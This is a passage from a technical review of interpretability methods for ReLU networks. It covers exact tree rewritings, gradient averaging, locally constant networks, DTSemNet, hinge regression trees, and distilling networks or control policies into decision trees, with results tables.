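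| Data | Measure | Network | After merging | Average number of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with one variable | squared error (lower is better) | 0.049 | 0.072 | 10.3 |
| Two circles | AUC (higher is better) | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
| House prices | squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
| FICO credit data | AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |

Merging regions reduces accuracy where the true relationship is strongly curved, but not where it is close to a single linear model. On the FICO data, where one network had 7,423 regions, one or two linear models usually performed as well as the network. In the home-lending network, merging reduced 62 regions to three, and the test AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.839.

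After step 4, the result is a surrogate for the network, no longer an exact rewriting of it. Sudjianto and colleagues report how well the surrogate predicts the data but not how often it agrees with the network. A higher AUC than the network's is a good reason to use the merged models instead, but any explanation read from them then describes the merged models, not the network. Separately fitted pieces generally do not meet at their boundaries as the original ones did, so the output can now jump there. The original network is also still needed to determine which merged model applies to an input.

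The three home-lending models have quite different main variables. Credit score and loan-to-value ratio matter most in the largest group, which holds 85% of the loans. Whether the borrower is behind on payments matters most in a group where 90% default. In the smallest group, where few default, the most important variable is whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis. This last model needs caution because its group has 219 loans, only about 32 of them defaults, and the data contain 55 variables. Its AUC of 0.987 was measured on those same loans and will probably be lower on new ones.

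Sudjianto and colleagues can also turn the merged models into a small network with one hidden neuron per model, then train it further. This restores continuity, and a network with three neurons scored 0.837 on the home-lending test data.

### Averaging gradients

Another repair averages the linear models' weights over several inputs without changing the network. SmoothGrad, a common method, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each variable. At (1.9, 0), about 76% of the noisy copies have weights (2, −2) and 24% have (0, −4), so the average is (1.52, −2.48). At (2.1, 0), the shares are reversed and the average is (0.48, −3.52). Between these two points, the averaged weight of x1 falls gradually from 1.52 to 0.48, while the exact weight drops abruptly from 2 to 0.

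*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that such averages can never change abruptly. The limit on their rate of change is proportional to the network's largest gradient, does not depend on the number of input variables, and halves when the noise doubles. But (1.52, −2.48) describes a blurred version of the network rather than its linear model in either region, and the blur grows with the noise.

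Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured this trade-off on images. They scored the graininess of an importance map by its average spatial frequency, and used the change in that score to estimate how far a method departs from the original network. SmoothGrad lowered the score from 0.390 to 0.286 on a small ReLU network, but only from 0.263 to 0.247 on the larger, widely used ResNet-50. The estimate of departure is rough, since two maps can be equally grainy and highlight different pixels.

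Mehrpanah and colleagues also retrained the small network with a smoothed version of ReLU. The retrained network's gradients had a graininess of only 0.202 without any averaging. Those gradients are faithful to the network that produced them, but its smooth activation rules out an exact rewriting.

Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Ghorbani and colleagues attacked, averages each variable's gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in the variable. With (0, 0) as the reference, the output of the example network stays at −1 until x1 reaches 1, rises at a rate of 2 until x1 reaches 2, and then stays level. The contribution of x1 is therefore 1.8 at (1.9, 0) and 2.0 at (2.1, 0), instead of 3.8 and 0. The contributions always add up to exactly the difference between the output and the reference output, but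 they depend on the choice of reference and describe the whole path, not the region around the input.

Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest to attack of the three methods they tested, though they could still attack it. A variant of integrated gradients, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), improved stability as much on ReLU networks as on networks with smooth activations. This suggests that the sharp corners of ReLU are not the main cause of the instability the variant reduces. The gradient of a smooth network can also change a great deal over a short distance.

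### Leaving out some of the neurons

Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to regional models in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*. They consider a regional model inconsistent as an explanation because it adds up the effects of all the active neurons, including those that count against the predicted class. They instead select a connected set of neurons that favour the class and compute the linear model of those alone.

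In the example network at (2.1, 0), neuron 1 adds 2(x1 − x2) to the output and neuron 2 subtracts 2(x1 + x2 − 2). Keeping neurons 1 and 3 and dropping neuron 2 gives the weights (2, −2), the same as at (1.9, 0), so the jump disappears. But with the constant −3, the remaining formula gives 1.2 where the network gives 1. The difference is small because neuron 2 has only just switched on. At (3, 0), the formula gives 3 while the network still gives 1. This kind of explanation includes only the evidence for a class. Leaving out the evidence against it is a serious omission if someone wants to know what would change the prediction.

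### Are unstable weights wrong?

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods they attacked, arguing that the fault lies with the network. A gradient measures the network's sensitivity at one input, so if that sensitivity really differs between two similar inputs, the gradient should differ too. Mehrpanah and colleagues similarly argue that grainy gradients show the network's reliance on fine detail in the image rather than noise.

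This defence is sound for the weights. A small increase in x1 raises the example network's output at (1.9, 0) but has no effect at (2.1, 0), so any method that assigns x1 the same weight at both points is wrong about at least one of them.

The defence is much weaker for contributions, because they measure x1 from zero, which here lies in a different region. The output rises by only 1.8 as x1 goes from 0 to 1.9, so the contribution's fall from 3.8 to 0 comes mostly from extending each formula far outside its region.

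Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influences the output, including erratic effects. But to learn about the underlying subject, such as what makes borrowers default, people should rely only on effects that persist across similar cases, so an explanation may need to be more stable than the model. Running the network on a changed input shows the effect of that particular change, such as whether a loan applicant with a slightly higher income would be accepted. This works without the weights, whether or not the change crosses a boundary.

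## Training a network that is a decision tree

One can also choose a tree's depth first and train the tree by gradient descent, as if it were a network, instead of converting a trained network. But oblique trees are hard to train, and the methods below differ mainly in how they handle this difficulty.

### Why oblique trees are hard to train

Gradient descent needs an error that changes gradually with the weights. In a tree, a tiny change to a test's weights usually leaves every training example on the same path, so the error doesn't change and the gradient is zero. When an example does switch branches, the error jumps.

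Older programs therefore build trees greedily from the top, choosing the best split of the examples at one node before moving on to the next, although the best split at each node need not lead to the best tree. With many variables, there are too many oblique splits to try them all. Murthy and colleagues cite a proof that finding the split with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their program, OC1, adjusts one weight at a time for as long as the split improves. This search can get stuck where no single adjustment helps, even though a much better split exists, so OC1 also makes random jumps and restarts.

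Other methods optimise the tree as a whole. Lee and Jaakkola note that exact methods do not scale much beyond depth 4, and they regarded TAO (tree alternating optimisation) as the most accurate method at the time. TAO starts from a complete tree and retrains one test at a time as a linear classifier while holding the rest of the tree fixed.

A "soft" tree avoids the zero gradients by sending each input down both branches, for instance with weight 0.7 on one side and 0.3 on the other, and averaging the outputs of the leaves it reaches. It trains well but has no single path to read, and forcing it to choose one branch at each split can greatly reduce its accuracy. *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent* (2021) reports that one soft tree recognised 95.2% of printed letters when inputs could reach many leaves, but only 60.4% when each could reach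 one or two.

### A tree made from a network's gradients

Lee and Jaakkola's locally constant networks rely on the fact that a ReLU network's gradient is constant within each region. In the example network, the gradient of y is (2, −2) for the pattern 101, (0, −4) for 111 and (0, 0) everywhere else. A model that receives only the gradient, and not the input itself, must therefore give the same output throughout a region. Since oblique tests separate the regions, this model is an oblique tree with constant leaves.

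Four of the six regions have the same gradient of y, (0, 0), so that gradient alone cannot distinguish them. Lee and Jaakkola use the gradients of all the hidden neurons instead. The gradient of h2, for example, is (0, 0) in pattern 100 and (1, 1) in pattern 110.

For their proofs they use a simpler form, in which a lookup table assigns an answer to each activation pattern. They show that the two forms can represent the same functions, because the neurons' gradients and the activation pattern determine each other.

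### Both directions of the equivalence

A tree can be turned into a network by giving each test its own neuron in a single hidden layer, with the test's weights and constant. Each neuron is on exactly when the answer to its test is "yes", so the activation pattern lists the answers to all the tests. The lookup table can then follow the tree's path through those answers and ignore the other tests. For the example's two-test class tree, the neurons are x1 − x2 − 1.5 and 0.25 − x2, and the table gives "yes" for the pattern 11 and "no" for the other three.

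Turning a network into a tree starts with rearranging it so that each layer has one neuron. Each neuron then receives the original input and the outputs of all earlier neurons, with zero weights between neurons that used to share a layer. The example network becomes three layers, in which neuron 2 gives neuron 1's output zero weight and neuron 3 uses the outputs of both. The on/off condition of neuron i becomes the test on level i, as when converting an ordinary trained network, and the leaves hold the table's answers. One neuron per layer is therefore the most flexible arrangement for a given number of neurons, since any other is a special case with some weights set to zero. Lee and Jaakkola use only this form in their experiments.

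The equivalence holds for the two classes of functions but not for models of a given size. A network with M neurons always converts to a tree of depth M with up to 2^M leaves. The construction that converts a tree of depth M to a network may need 2^M − 1 neurons, because each test in the tree can have its own weights.

### Which trees the sharing rules out

In the one-neuron-per-layer form, a test's effective weights are its neuron's own weights on the input, plus a multiple of the effective weights of each earlier neuron that is on. With 12 neurons and 2,048 inputs, about 24,700 numbers determine all 4,095 tests, which would contain about 8.4 million numbers if written out separately.

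Lee and Jaakkola derive a restriction from this. If the paths to two tests on the same level differ in a single answer, the formulas of the two tests, both weights and constants, differ by a multiple of the formula of the test that was answered differently. In the example network, with neuron 1 on, neuron 3's test is x1 − x2 − 1 when neuron 2 is off and 1 − 2x2 when it is on. The difference is −1 times neuron 2's formula, x1 + x2 − 2. If the paths differ in several answers, the difference is a weighted sum of the formulas of all the tests that were answered differently.

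This excludes some ordinary trees. A lender's tree might test income at the root, then debts on one branch and savings on the other. Two neurons cannot represent this tree, because no rescaling makes the difference between the debts test and the savings test a multiple of the income test. Nor can two neurons represent a tree that tests income, then compares debts with 10,000 on one branch and 20,000 on the other, because the second boundary can bend where it crosses the first but cannot jump. Three neurons are enough for either tree, but they add a third level.

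### Annealing, forward gradients and DropConnect

A lookup table provides no gradient for training, so the practical version feeds the neurons' gradients into a linear model for classification, or into a small network for predicting quantities. But when a neuron is off, its gradient is zero whatever its weights are. A small change to the weights then has no effect, so there is no signal showing which direction to move them.

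Lee and Jaakkola therefore begin with softplus, ln(1 + e^z), a smooth curve that resembles ReLU. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. At z = −1 it is about 0.27, so a neuron that would be off under ReLU still contributes something. During training they use the mixture

λ · max(0, z) + (1 − λ) · ln(1 + e^z),

and raise λ in proportion to the number of passes through the data, until only ReLU is left. The finished model is then an exact hard tree.

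Every prediction requires the gradients of all M neurons with respect to the input. Separate backward passes would repeat much of the work, so the program calculates the gradients in order from the first neuron to the last and reuses the earlier ones. This reduces the number of steps from order M³ to order M².

They also use DropConnect, which sets randomly chosen weights to zero at each training step. Because the tree's tests share weights, this changes many of them at once. It can also switch on a neuron that would otherwise stay off, which gives training a usable signal.

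The procedure is more complicated than training an ordinary network and then converting it. Orfanos and Lelis left locally constant networks out of their experiments with controllers because it is unclear how the gradual change to ReLU should work when a system learns from data it collects during training.

### Results on molecules and elsewhere

Lee and Jaakkola tested the method on five data sets about molecules, a field where tree-based models were still among the best. They compared it with TAO, with CART (the standard greedy method for axis-aligned trees) and with random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. The scores are AUC, except for PDBbind, where they are root-mean-square errors (RMSE) in predicting how strongly a molecule binds to a protein:

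| Data set | CART | TAO | Locally constant network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 0.544 | 0.627 | 0.728 | 0.796 |
| Bace | 0.652 | 0.734 | 0.839 | 0.869 |
| SIDER | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.624 | 0.685 |
| Tox21 | 0.651 | 0.676 | 0.781 | 0.839 |
| PDBbind (lower is better) | 1.573 | – | 1.508 | 1.256 |

The locally constant network was the best single tree on every data set, by about 0.1 on three of them, but a random forest of 500 trees always beat it. A sum of several such networks, in their smooth softplus version, closed less than half of the gap to the forest on HIV (0.757), matched the forest on SIDER (0.685), and beat it on Bace (0.874) and PDBbind (1.219).

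Lee and Jaakkola ran an ablation on the HIV data, removing parts of the method to see what each contributes. Without the gradual change from softplus, the network failed to fit even the training data. Adding the change solved that problem, and DropConnect improved the results on both training and test data. TAO fitted the training data about as well as the locally constant network, but it and the other tree methods soon overfitted as the trees grew deeper, while the network kept improving. Lee and Jaakkola attribute this difference to the network's shared weights.

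A ReLU network of the same one-neuron-per-layer form that outputs its regional linear models directly scored higher than the constant-leaf network on three of the four classification tasks, with 0.737 on HIV and 0.677 on SIDER. An exact tree for this network has the same kind of tests but linear leaves instead of constant ones. Training it requires neither gradients as inputs nor a special activation function, so for those tasks the simpler network would have been at least as good.

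*Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent* reports an independent rerun of the method with the published code. The method largely kept its advantage on molecules, scoring 0.738 on HIV and 0.791 on Bace, but on PDBbind its error was 1.39, compared with 1.35 for plain linear regression. It was often weak on other kinds of data. It recognised 66.3% of printed letters, compared with 70.1% for CART and 87.4% for TAO, and got 67.1% on a forest-cover data set where CART got 77.9%. On one large data set, training did not converge. The shared weights plausibly explain both the good and the bad results. They prevent overfitting when there are 2,048 inputs and few examples, but distinguishing 26 letters from 16 measurements probably takes many unrelated tests.

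### Can people read these trees?

Lee and Jaakkola tried depths from 2 to 12. Each input for the classification tasks has 2,048 yes/no indicators of chemical substructures, so a path through a tree of depth 12 can involve about 24,600 weights and constants.

The number of leaves is a smaller problem than it seems. On the Bace data, a tree of depth 12 has 4,096 possible leaves, but the training molecules reached only 86 of them. An ordinary decision tree would have no basis for an answer at a leaf that no training example reaches, but here the shared weights provide one. About 8% of the test molecules landed in such leaves, and their AUC was 0.889, compared with 0.839 for the rest. At depth 11 the AUC was lower for the molecules in such leaves, at 0.773 compared with 0.843 for the rest. The data set has only 1,513 molecules, so the AUC for these leaves probably depends on a dozen test molecules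 or fewer at each depth.

The length of the tests is harder to deal with. An explanation of the prediction for a single molecule can leave out every substructure the molecule lacks, since those terms are zero, but the tests in the tree stay just as long. Lee and Jaakkola draw a 16-leaf tree for the HIV data that shows only the largest weights in each test, and they call it a proof of concept. The drawn tree is only a surrogate for the full one, because many small weights together can change the result of a test. They do not report how often that happens.

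Limiting the number of variables in each test during training is safer. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) describes several methods that allow only two variables per test, so each boundary can be drawn as a line on a two-dimensional plot. GradTree, the method in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), trains hard trees with one variable per test. These trees are easier to read but need more tests where the true boundary is slanted.

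### DTSemNet: a tree written as a ReLU network

Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, take the opposite approach to weight sharing. Their network, DTSemNet, has a separate set of weights for every test, so it can represent any oblique tree of the chosen shape. It works as follows:

1. For each test, calculate the weighted sum t, which is positive for "yes" and negative for "no".
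2. Pass it through two ReLU neurons to get ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t). One of them is the absolute value of t, and the other is zero.
3. Give each leaf a score by adding up these outputs over all the tests in the tree. For a test on the leaf's path, include only the output that agrees with the path. For any other test, include both.
4. Choose the leaf with the highest score.

The leaf that the tree would choose scores the sum of the absolute values of all the tests. Any other leaf disagrees with at least one test result and loses that test's value, so its score is lower. In the example's class tree, the input (2, −1) gives t = 1.5 for x1 − x2 > 1.5 and t = 1.25 for x2 < 0.25. The "yes" leaf scores 1.5 + 1.25 = 2.75, the leaf for failing only the second test scores 1.5, and the leaf for failing the first scores 1.25.

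The scores change gradually with the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network even though each input goes to exactly one leaf. Training minimises a smooth function of the scores, as with any classifier, and may stop at a suboptimal solution.

On the letters, DTSemNet reached 89.2%, compared with 87.4% for TAO, and on MNIST's handwritten digits it reached 96.2%, compared with 95.1%. Training on MNIST took about 5 minutes, compared with a reported 20 minutes for TAO. Over eight data sets with TAO's own published results, DTSemNet led by about one percentage point on average. Panda and colleagues also report much larger leads for small trees, such as 93.3% against 64.6% on another set of digits. The TAO figures for these small trees come from a third group, and TAO's code is not public, so part of the difference may be due to the implementation.

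Predicting quantities is harder, because each leaf then has its own linear model and choosing one leaf gives no gradient for the tests. A common workaround, the straight-through estimator, chooses one leaf when calculating the output but treats the choice as smooth when calculating gradients. This left many leaves almost unused. In one run on a data set of CT scans, only 8 of the 32 leaves had more than 180 examples. Panda and colleagues instead average the models of the four highest-scoring leaves, then gradually reduce the number to one. This left 20 leaves with more than 180 examples and cut the average error from 1.45 to 1.09. They call the method approximation-free because outputs and gradients always come from the same function. But that function averages several leaves until the last stage, when the tests no longer change, so training never adjusts the tests while using one leaf at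 a time, as the finished tree does.

The resulting trees vary greatly in how readable they are. The MNIST tree has 255 tests with 780 pixel weights each, or about 199,000 numbers. A tree that lands a simulated spacecraft has 31 tests on 8 variables, or 279 numbers. It earned an average reward of 252.5, compared with 245 for an ordinary network with the same number of parameters.

### The Hinge Regression Tree: two linear models per split

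Li, Lin and Xu (2026), in *Hinge Regression Tree*, return to building the tree one node at a time, but make each split an easier problem. At every node they fit two linear formulas and predict with whichever is larger, or whichever is smaller. The test then comes from the formulas, because the boundary lies where they are equal. The example network has this structure, since its output can be written as

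y = max(−1, min(2x1 − 2x2 − 3, 1 − 4x2)).

The two formulas inside the minimum are equal where x1 + x2 = 2, which is the boundary of neuron 2. Each choice between two formulas corresponds to one ReLU neuron, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

To fit a node, the program assigns each example to the formula that currently applies to it, fits each formula to its own examples by least squares, and repeats. Li and colleagues show that, while the assignments stay fixed, this is a form of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. On a rapidly oscillating curve, taking full steps, which move all the way to the new fit each time, soon assigned all the examples to one formula. Half steps cycled without converging, but steps of a tenth or less converged. A version that shortens the step until the error falls is guaranteed to converge, though not necessarily to the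 best split.

A whole tree of this kind is generally not a ReLU network. The program fits the formulas in different branches separately, so the output can jump at the upper boundaries, whereas a ReLU network's output is continuous.

Li and colleagues compared their trees with an earlier version of DTSemNet. The table uses the 2026 results instead, and gives RMSE with the number of leaves in brackets (for DTSemNet, the maximum for its depth):

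| Data set | DTSemNet | Hinge Regression Tree | TAO with linear leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 2.13 (32) | 2.11 (4) | 2.07 |
| Computer activity | 2.48 (32) | 2.56 (4) | 2.58 |
| Ailerons (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.65 (32) | 1.64 (4) | 1.74 |
| CT scans | 1.09 (32) | 1.41 (93) | 1.16 |
| Song release years | 8.99 (64) | 8.97 (16) | 9.08 |

On three of the five data sets, four leaves were enough to come within about 3% of DTSemNet or slightly beat it. For the abalone data, which have 8 variables, the tree has three tests and four formulas, or 63 numbers in all, few enough to work through by hand. Some of these problems are nearly linear, since a single linear formula has an error of 2.23 on abalone and 1.75 on ailerons. On computer activity, however, four formulas reduce the error from 10.05 to 2.56. The CT scans, with 384 variables, are the exception, because the greedy method used 93 leaves there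 and still did worse than the 32-leaf tree whose tests were trained together.

*Hinge Regression Trees and HRT-Boost* (Li, Xu and Yan, 2026) adds up many hinge trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. The sums are competitive with standard ensembles and often more compact, but ten trees with four leaves each can combine into up to 4^10 (about a million) different linear formulas.

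## Fitting a small tree to a network, and training networks that small trees fit

If a network's exact tree is too large to read, one can fit a small surrogate tree instead. The usual method, *distillation*, fits the tree to a trained network without changing the network. A second method, *tree regularisation*, changes the training so that a small tree can approximate the finished network.

### Distillation

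Distillation takes four steps:

1. Collect inputs, either real examples or artificial ones.
2. Run them through the network and use its outputs as labels. The method does not need the true answers.
3. Grow a tree on these labels, usually an axis-aligned one, by repeatedly adding the test that best separates the classes.
4. Stop at a chosen size, or prune the tree by removing tests that do not improve its agreement with the network on held-out inputs.

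For the example network, suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the square where x1 runs from 0 to 2 and x2 from −1 to 1. The network's class is "yes" when x1 − x2 > 1.5 and x2 < 0.25, which covers 27% of the square. The best axis-aligned tree with two tests predicts "yes" when x1 > 1 and x2 < 0, and its fidelity is 91.4%. Trees with staircase boundaries raise this to 95.2% with four tests and 97.6% with eight, so each doubling of the tree roughly halves its disagreement with the network. Slanted boundaries that involve more variables require much larger trees. For a regular staircase in d variables, halving the disagreement takes about 2^(d−1) times as many steps, or 512 times as many for ten variables.

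These figures depend on the choice of inputs. If every input had x1 < x2, a tree with no tests that always answers "no" would agree with the network every time. Real examples match the inputs on which people will use the network, but they run out quickly as the tree gets deeper. With 1,000 examples, a test six levels below the root receives only about 16 on average. The network can label any number of artificial inputs, but these may be unrealistic.

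### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes TREPAN, a well-known program from the mid-1990s that generates artificial inputs where the tree is short of data. If a branch contains only patients over 50 with high cholesterol, for example, TREPAN draws random values for all the variables, subject to those two conditions, and labels the resulting "patients" with the network. It considers at least 1,000 examples, real and artificial, before it chooses the next test.

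It draws each variable separately from its distribution in the training data. An artificial patient can therefore combine values that never occur together, such as male and pregnant, and the tree may waste tests on such cases.

TREPAN always expands the leaf with the most room for improvement, whereas most tree programs of the time finished one branch before starting the next. It measures room for improvement as the share of inputs that reach the leaf times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that receives 10% of inputs and disagrees with the network on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it before a leaf that receives 40% and disagrees on a tenth of them, which scores 0.04. Growth stops when every leaf almost certainly contains a single class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

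TREPAN's tests can also have the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". An ordinary tree needs five tests to check whether at least two of three conditions hold, while a TREPAN tree needs only one.

Craven and Shavlik compared the results with C4.5, a standard program that grows trees directly from the data:

| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests, C4.5 | Tests, TREPAN |
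|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The advantage probably comes from the network's labels and the extra examples. TREPAN's more complicated tests do not explain it, because another program that learned such tests directly from the data did no better than C4.5 overall. On the promoter data, the tree matched the true answers more often than it matched the network's predictions, so it works better as a classifier than as an explanation of the network.

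Counting only tests makes these trees look simpler than they are. If each condition inside a test counts separately, the promoter tree has 23.8 conditions, compared with 11.2 for the C4.5 tree. The networks were small by today's standards, with one hidden layer of at most 40 neurons.

### Better sampling

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate more realistic artificial inputs by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data, which preserves some of the relationships between variables. In an axis-aligned tree, the tests above a node confine its inputs to a box, and they use a formula to sample from the mixture directly inside that box. An older method, "born-again" trees, samples from the whole input space and discards inputs that fall outside the box. For a node that one input in a thousand reaches, it discards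 about 999 of every 1,000 samples.

When fitted to imitate neural networks, the new trees had higher fidelity than CART's on all five data sets, usually by a small margin. On breast cancer data, the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false positives, was 0.956 for the new trees and 0.949 for CART's. On skin disease data, the scores were 0.997 and 0.964.

The extra sampling also made the trees more repeatable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same random forest, which predicts diabetes, and counted how often two trees had the same test in the same place. With 2,000 samples per test, the tests matched 52% of the time, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%. They prove that with enough samples the tree converges on the tree the same greedy procedure would grow from unlimited data. This guarantees that the tree is stable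 but not that it is faithful to the model, since even the greedy tree from unlimited data can imitate the model poorly if it is too small.

The diabetes tree also revealed a fault. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, unrelated diagnoses such as nail fungus lowered the predicted risk. A physician suggested that patients with these diagnoses had recently seen a doctor, who may already have advised them on avoiding diabetes. Bastani and colleagues then confirmed the effect in both the forest and the data. That check is essential because an odd rule in a surrogate may be an error in the surrogate rather than a feature of the model it approximates.

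All these programs use only the network's inputs and outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proves that using its internal values as well can make the search much faster. If the network already represents the steps of a suitable tree as weighted sums of those values, an algorithm can find the tree in polynomial time, which no known method achieves from queries alone. The proof does not establish whether a given trained network meets this condition.

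### Soft labels and soft trees

A soft label records the network's probability for each class, such as 0.7 for "3" and 0.25 for "8", while a hard label records only the class with the highest output. Training on soft labels therefore gives the tree information about the other likely classes. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, train trees on a combination of soft labels and the true labels.

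Their trees are soft as well as oblique. Each test computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and sends the input to the right with probability

p = σ(β(w·x + b)),

where σ is the sigmoid, w and b are the test's weights and constant, and β controls how abruptly the probability changes. Every leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Gradient descent adjusts all the tests and leaves together. A penalty encourages each test to send about half its inputs each way, because otherwise some tests send nearly everything down one branch and stop learning.

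| Data | Soft tree, true labels only | Distilled soft tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect Four positions | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Printed letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

Distillation closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network on the digits, but only about a sixth on the letters. Training the tree better can help as much as using a teacher network. DTSemNet, the tree-shaped network described earlier, does not imitate another network. It later came close to the distilled tree's accuracy on MNIST with the same number of tests, and clearly beat it on the letters.

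Nobody can work through the MNIST tree by hand, but one can draw each test as a picture, and some of the pictures make sense. In a smaller tree, one test that separates 3s from 8s checks for ink in the two places where it would close the gaps in a 3 and make it an 8.

Frosst and Hinton explain a prediction by the tests on the path to the most probable leaf. This is slightly incomplete, because the most probable leaf can lie below the less probable branch. If the root gives its branches probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the next tests split the 0.6 into 0.3 and 0.3 and the 0.4 into 0.36 and 0.04, the most probable leaf is below the 0.4 branch. Explaining why that leaf is the most probable requires looking at the other branches too.

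Ordinary hard trees can learn from soft labels if they use regression to predict the network's output for every class. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) reports that this raised accuracy by about 1 to 5%.

### Trees from control policies

When a network controls a machine or plays a game, its actions affect which inputs it receives next. A tree trained only on situations that the network encounters may make a small mistake, reach an unfamiliar situation and then make worse mistakes. DAGGER, an established method, addresses this by letting the tree act and recording the situations it reaches. It labels each one with the action the network would take, adds these examples to the training data and trains a new tree.

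*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that adds weights to the data. For each situation, VIPER estimates how much total reward the worst possible action would lose, and it samples situations in proportion to that loss. For example, either push will do when a pole is nearly upright, but the wrong push ends the run when the pole is about to fall, so the tree should use its tests on the second kind of situation.

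Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which fidelity is a completely misleading measure of performance. A policy that agrees with the best one in every situation but one gets no reward, while a policy that disagrees with it in nearly every situation gets almost the maximum.

VIPER produced these trees:

| Task | Tests in the tree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 1 | perfect score |
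| Simplified Pong | 15 | perfect score in trial runs |
| Atari Pong | 384 | perfect score |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 4,878 | 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network |

To get a perfect score at Atari Pong, DAGGER without the weights needed a tree about ten times as large as VIPER's. VIPER's tree takes seven quantities as input, such as the ball's position and speed, while the network it imitates takes the screen image. The tree therefore cannot show how the network finds the ball in the image.

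The main aim was to prove that the trees are safe. For simplified Pong, an automatic solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one test at the top of the tree, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault. Unlike the proofs for exact trees described earlier, a proof or counterexample for a distilled tree therefore applies only to the tree, so the guarantee is useful only if the tree replaces the network.

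A tree that a computer can check may still be too large for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for growing many nodes without regard to whether a person could follow them. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their performance.

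Results from 2026 vary just as widely. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) fits a tree with 100 leaves to a network that reconfigures a power grid. The tree's top choice matched the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test situations, and its top three included that action in 99.9%. A forest of 100 much larger trees matched the top-ranked action in only 63.3%. The training labels were actions sampled at random from the network's probabilities, so the same situation could appear with different labels. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the forest blended these labels, while the small tree predicted the most common one.

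In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree had about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) limits the tree for a balancing task to depth 7, or at most 128 leaves, although the network has two layers of 256 neurons. It judges the tree mainly by whether it can keep its balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive trials, not by how closely its actions match the network's. That is the right criterion for a tree that will do the controlling, but not for one meant to explain the network.

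### Hard tasks and the choice of variables

Sometimes a tree is large only because its variables are badly chosen. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026), models predict what kind of roots a polynomial has from its coefficients. For quadratics, a tree reached 100% accuracy with the single variable b²/ac and a threshold close to 4, which is the rule b² > 4ac from school algebra. A network that received only a, b and c reached 99.3%, and a tree that tests a, b and c one at a time would need many splits to approximate the same curved boundary. Distillation does not find the right variable, so someone has to find it first.

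Restricting the tree to the neighbourhood of one input does not always help either. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces LIME's local linear model with a tree. The fidelity of axis-aligned trees levelled off or fell once the network had two or three layers. Soft trees approximated the network better.

### Average path length

Tree regularisation starts from the observation that many different networks can be about equally accurate on the same data. Some of them may be much easier to imitate than others, so it makes sense to look for those during training. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

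loss + λ · Ω(W),

where W stands for all the network's weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Ω is the *average path length*. To calculate Ω, they label a set of training inputs with the current network, grow and prune a tree on those labels, and count how many tests each input passes through on average. This is the number of yes/no questions a person would have to answer for a typical prediction.

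If the two-test tree for the example network tests x2 < 0 first, half of the square needs only that test and the other half needs both, so the average path length is 1.5. If x2 were below 0 for nine inputs in ten, the same tree would have an average of 1.9. Testing x1 > 1 first could then give a shorter average for the same predictions. The penalty therefore depends on the inputs and on the program that grows the tree, as well as on the network.

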